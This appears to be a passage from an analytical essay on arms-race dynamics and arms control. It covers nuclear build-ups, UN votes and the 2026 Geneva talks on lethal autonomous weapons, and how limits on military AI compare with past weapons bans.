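In *Arms Racing Under Nuclear Tripolarity* (Atlantic Council, 2022), Matthew Kroenig, a former Pentagon adviser, reached a similar view of the period since the Cold War. He points out that America is replacing its missiles, submarines and bombers because they are wearing out, and that it has not copied Russia's nuclear torpedoes. Russia began to modernise before America or China was building up. China kept a small arsenal for decades while the superpowers had tens of thousands of warheads.

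Kroenig allows a few exceptions. In 2018 the United States announced two new weapons in direct response to Russia's short-range arsenal, and Russia seems to have developed some of its stranger weapons to get past American missile defences. He is less sure about China, which the Pentagon expected to have at least 1,000 warheads by 2030. He considers four explanations:

1. China fears that America could destroy most of its missiles and shoot down the rest.
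2. China has changed its strategy and wants to be able to strike its enemies' nuclear forces.
3. China wants to deter the United States from defending Taiwan.
4. Xi Jinping thinks a great power should have a great arsenal.

China's build-up would be mainly a reaction to American weapons only if fear of an American first strike were driving it. Kroenig doubts that it is, because America began deploying missile defences long before China's expansion, and because China is putting many of its new missiles in fixed silos, which are easy to target.

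His test is too narrow to settle the matter. He looks for cases where a state responded to nuclear weapons with nuclear weapons, ideally of the same kind, but a state can respond to one weapon with a different one. By his own account, most analysts think Russia invests in short-range nuclear weapons because NATO's conventional forces are stronger. His test doesn't count that reaction to a rival. A long delay is also weaker evidence than he suggests if responses are usually slow, as the official history found. The Atlantic Council lists the Pentagon and Northrop Grumman, which builds American missiles and bombers, among the supporters of its nuclear work, though it says they do not influence its conclusions.

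*Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?* (Trachtenberg, 2020) argues that rivals have often responded to restraint by building more weapons. Britain cut its battleship programme in the early 1900s, and Germany increased its own. The United States capped its long-range missiles and gave up most missile defence in the 1970s, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing. Neither example is clear-cut. Britain had just launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which made every older battleship obsolete and gave Germany a chance to compete. The United States limited its number of missiles in the 1970s but fitted many of them with several warheads each. Its strategic warheads roughly doubled, so a Soviet planner who counted warheads would have seen little restraint.

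Wohlstetter's data on Soviet missile forces also fit poorly with a tight cycle of action and reaction. There is decent evidence, then, that nuclear rivals respond only weakly to each other. A rival is therefore unlikely to match a state's restraint without an agreement, but also unlikely to build much more because that state builds. Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, complained of the Soviets that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". If he was right, the Soviets kept building whatever the United States did.

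Military AI may develop differently from nuclear weapons. Nuclear arsenals take decades to replace, so budgets and bureaucratic habits can affect them more than the enemy's actions do. But Russian and Ukrainian engineers copy each other's drones within weeks.

### Talks on autonomous weapons

Most governments say they want rules for autonomous weapons. Computer Weekly reported that the UN committee on disarmament voted 164 to 5 for a resolution on them in November 2023. The full General Assembly passed *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 to 6, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported a similar vote in October 2026 in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These resolutions are not binding, so governments give up almost nothing by voting for them.

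The United States has moved away from the majority. In 2024 it supported a broader resolution on military AI, but in November 2025 it opposed a similar one, together with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that 166 states voted in favour. American diplomats objected that the text could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". The same day, the United States voted against a resolution on the dangers of AI in the command of nuclear weapons, which passed by 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions. The diplomats' stated reason, a dislike of global governance, did not depend on what any rival was doing.

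In February 2026, 85 countries attended a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain. Only 35 endorsed its non-binding principles, and the United States and China declined. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a similar document in Seoul in 2024. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said in A Coruña that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while adversaries remained free. If he was right about these incentives, a declaration with no way to check compliance could not have helped much.

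The most serious talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also bans blinding lasers. Government experts have worked on a draft text since 2024, and Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that more than 70 states would negotiate from it. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

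A conference in November then had to decide what to do with that work. *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (The News International, 2026) reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel did not. Decisions need the consent of all 128 member states. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text shrank. Løvold's organisation, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty.

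1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Friday afternoon the proposal was for a "framework protocol" that would mostly spell out existing law.
3. Overnight this became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.
4. At about two in the morning the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions".
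5. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia reportedly objected to those last phrases, and its delegates said that Moscow had not authorised them to agree to any negotiations. Løvold also blames the United States for weakening the text during the week. On 21 November the conference agreed to draw up an instrument by 2028 without settling whether it will be binding. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that the talks should work out which weapons humanitarian law already forbids and which ones states may keep under regulation (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

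The United States and Russia have shown that they don't want to be bound now, but neither has offered to accept a limit, so we don't know how either would respond if the other did. China has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban would cover few, if any, existing weapons.

Some American restraint may come from Congress. In June 2026 a Senate committee approved rules that would require that operators can supervise and stop autonomous weapons, create a register of failures and near misses, and forbid AI from making nuclear launch decisions. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Most of these rules would protect American troops from their own weapons, so they would be worth having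 even if China adopted none of them.

### What military AI shares with the successful cases

The software that lets a drone choose its own target is harder to detect than battleships or atmospheric nuclear tests were. In this respect AI is much closer to biological weapons, which a state could develop in ordinary-looking laboratories behind a civilian front. A total ban on autonomous weapons would be open to the same kind of cheating as the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention.

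A state that gave up military AI would also be hurt more if its rivals cheated. When Nixon gave up biological weapons, he could still rely on nuclear weapons, but an army that gave up AI guidance would have no obvious substitute against jamming at long range. Drones are also cheap enough that dozens of states and armed groups can build them, whereas the naval treaties needed the agreement of only a few governments with large shipyards.

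Narrower limits look more promising. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed that states ban autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects, and regulate the rest. Armies could then keep automatic defences against missiles and drones, much as they kept laser rangefinders under the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. Investigators could not inspect every drone, but they can look for violations by examining wreckage and the pattern of strikes. But most vehicles contain people, and a government that wants to hunt supply trucks will say it is targeting only the trucks.

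The use of AI in nuclear command most resembles the situation in 1991, when each side feared losing control of the weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government can verify the other's promise. But a leader who secretly handed that decision to a machine would mostly endanger his own country, so each side has good reason to keep the promise even if it suspects the other of cheating.

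Timing may matter too, since states banned blinding lasers before any army depended on them. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet in widespread use. By 2028, when the Geneva talks are due to finish, more armies may have built their tactics around such drones, which would make them much harder to give up.
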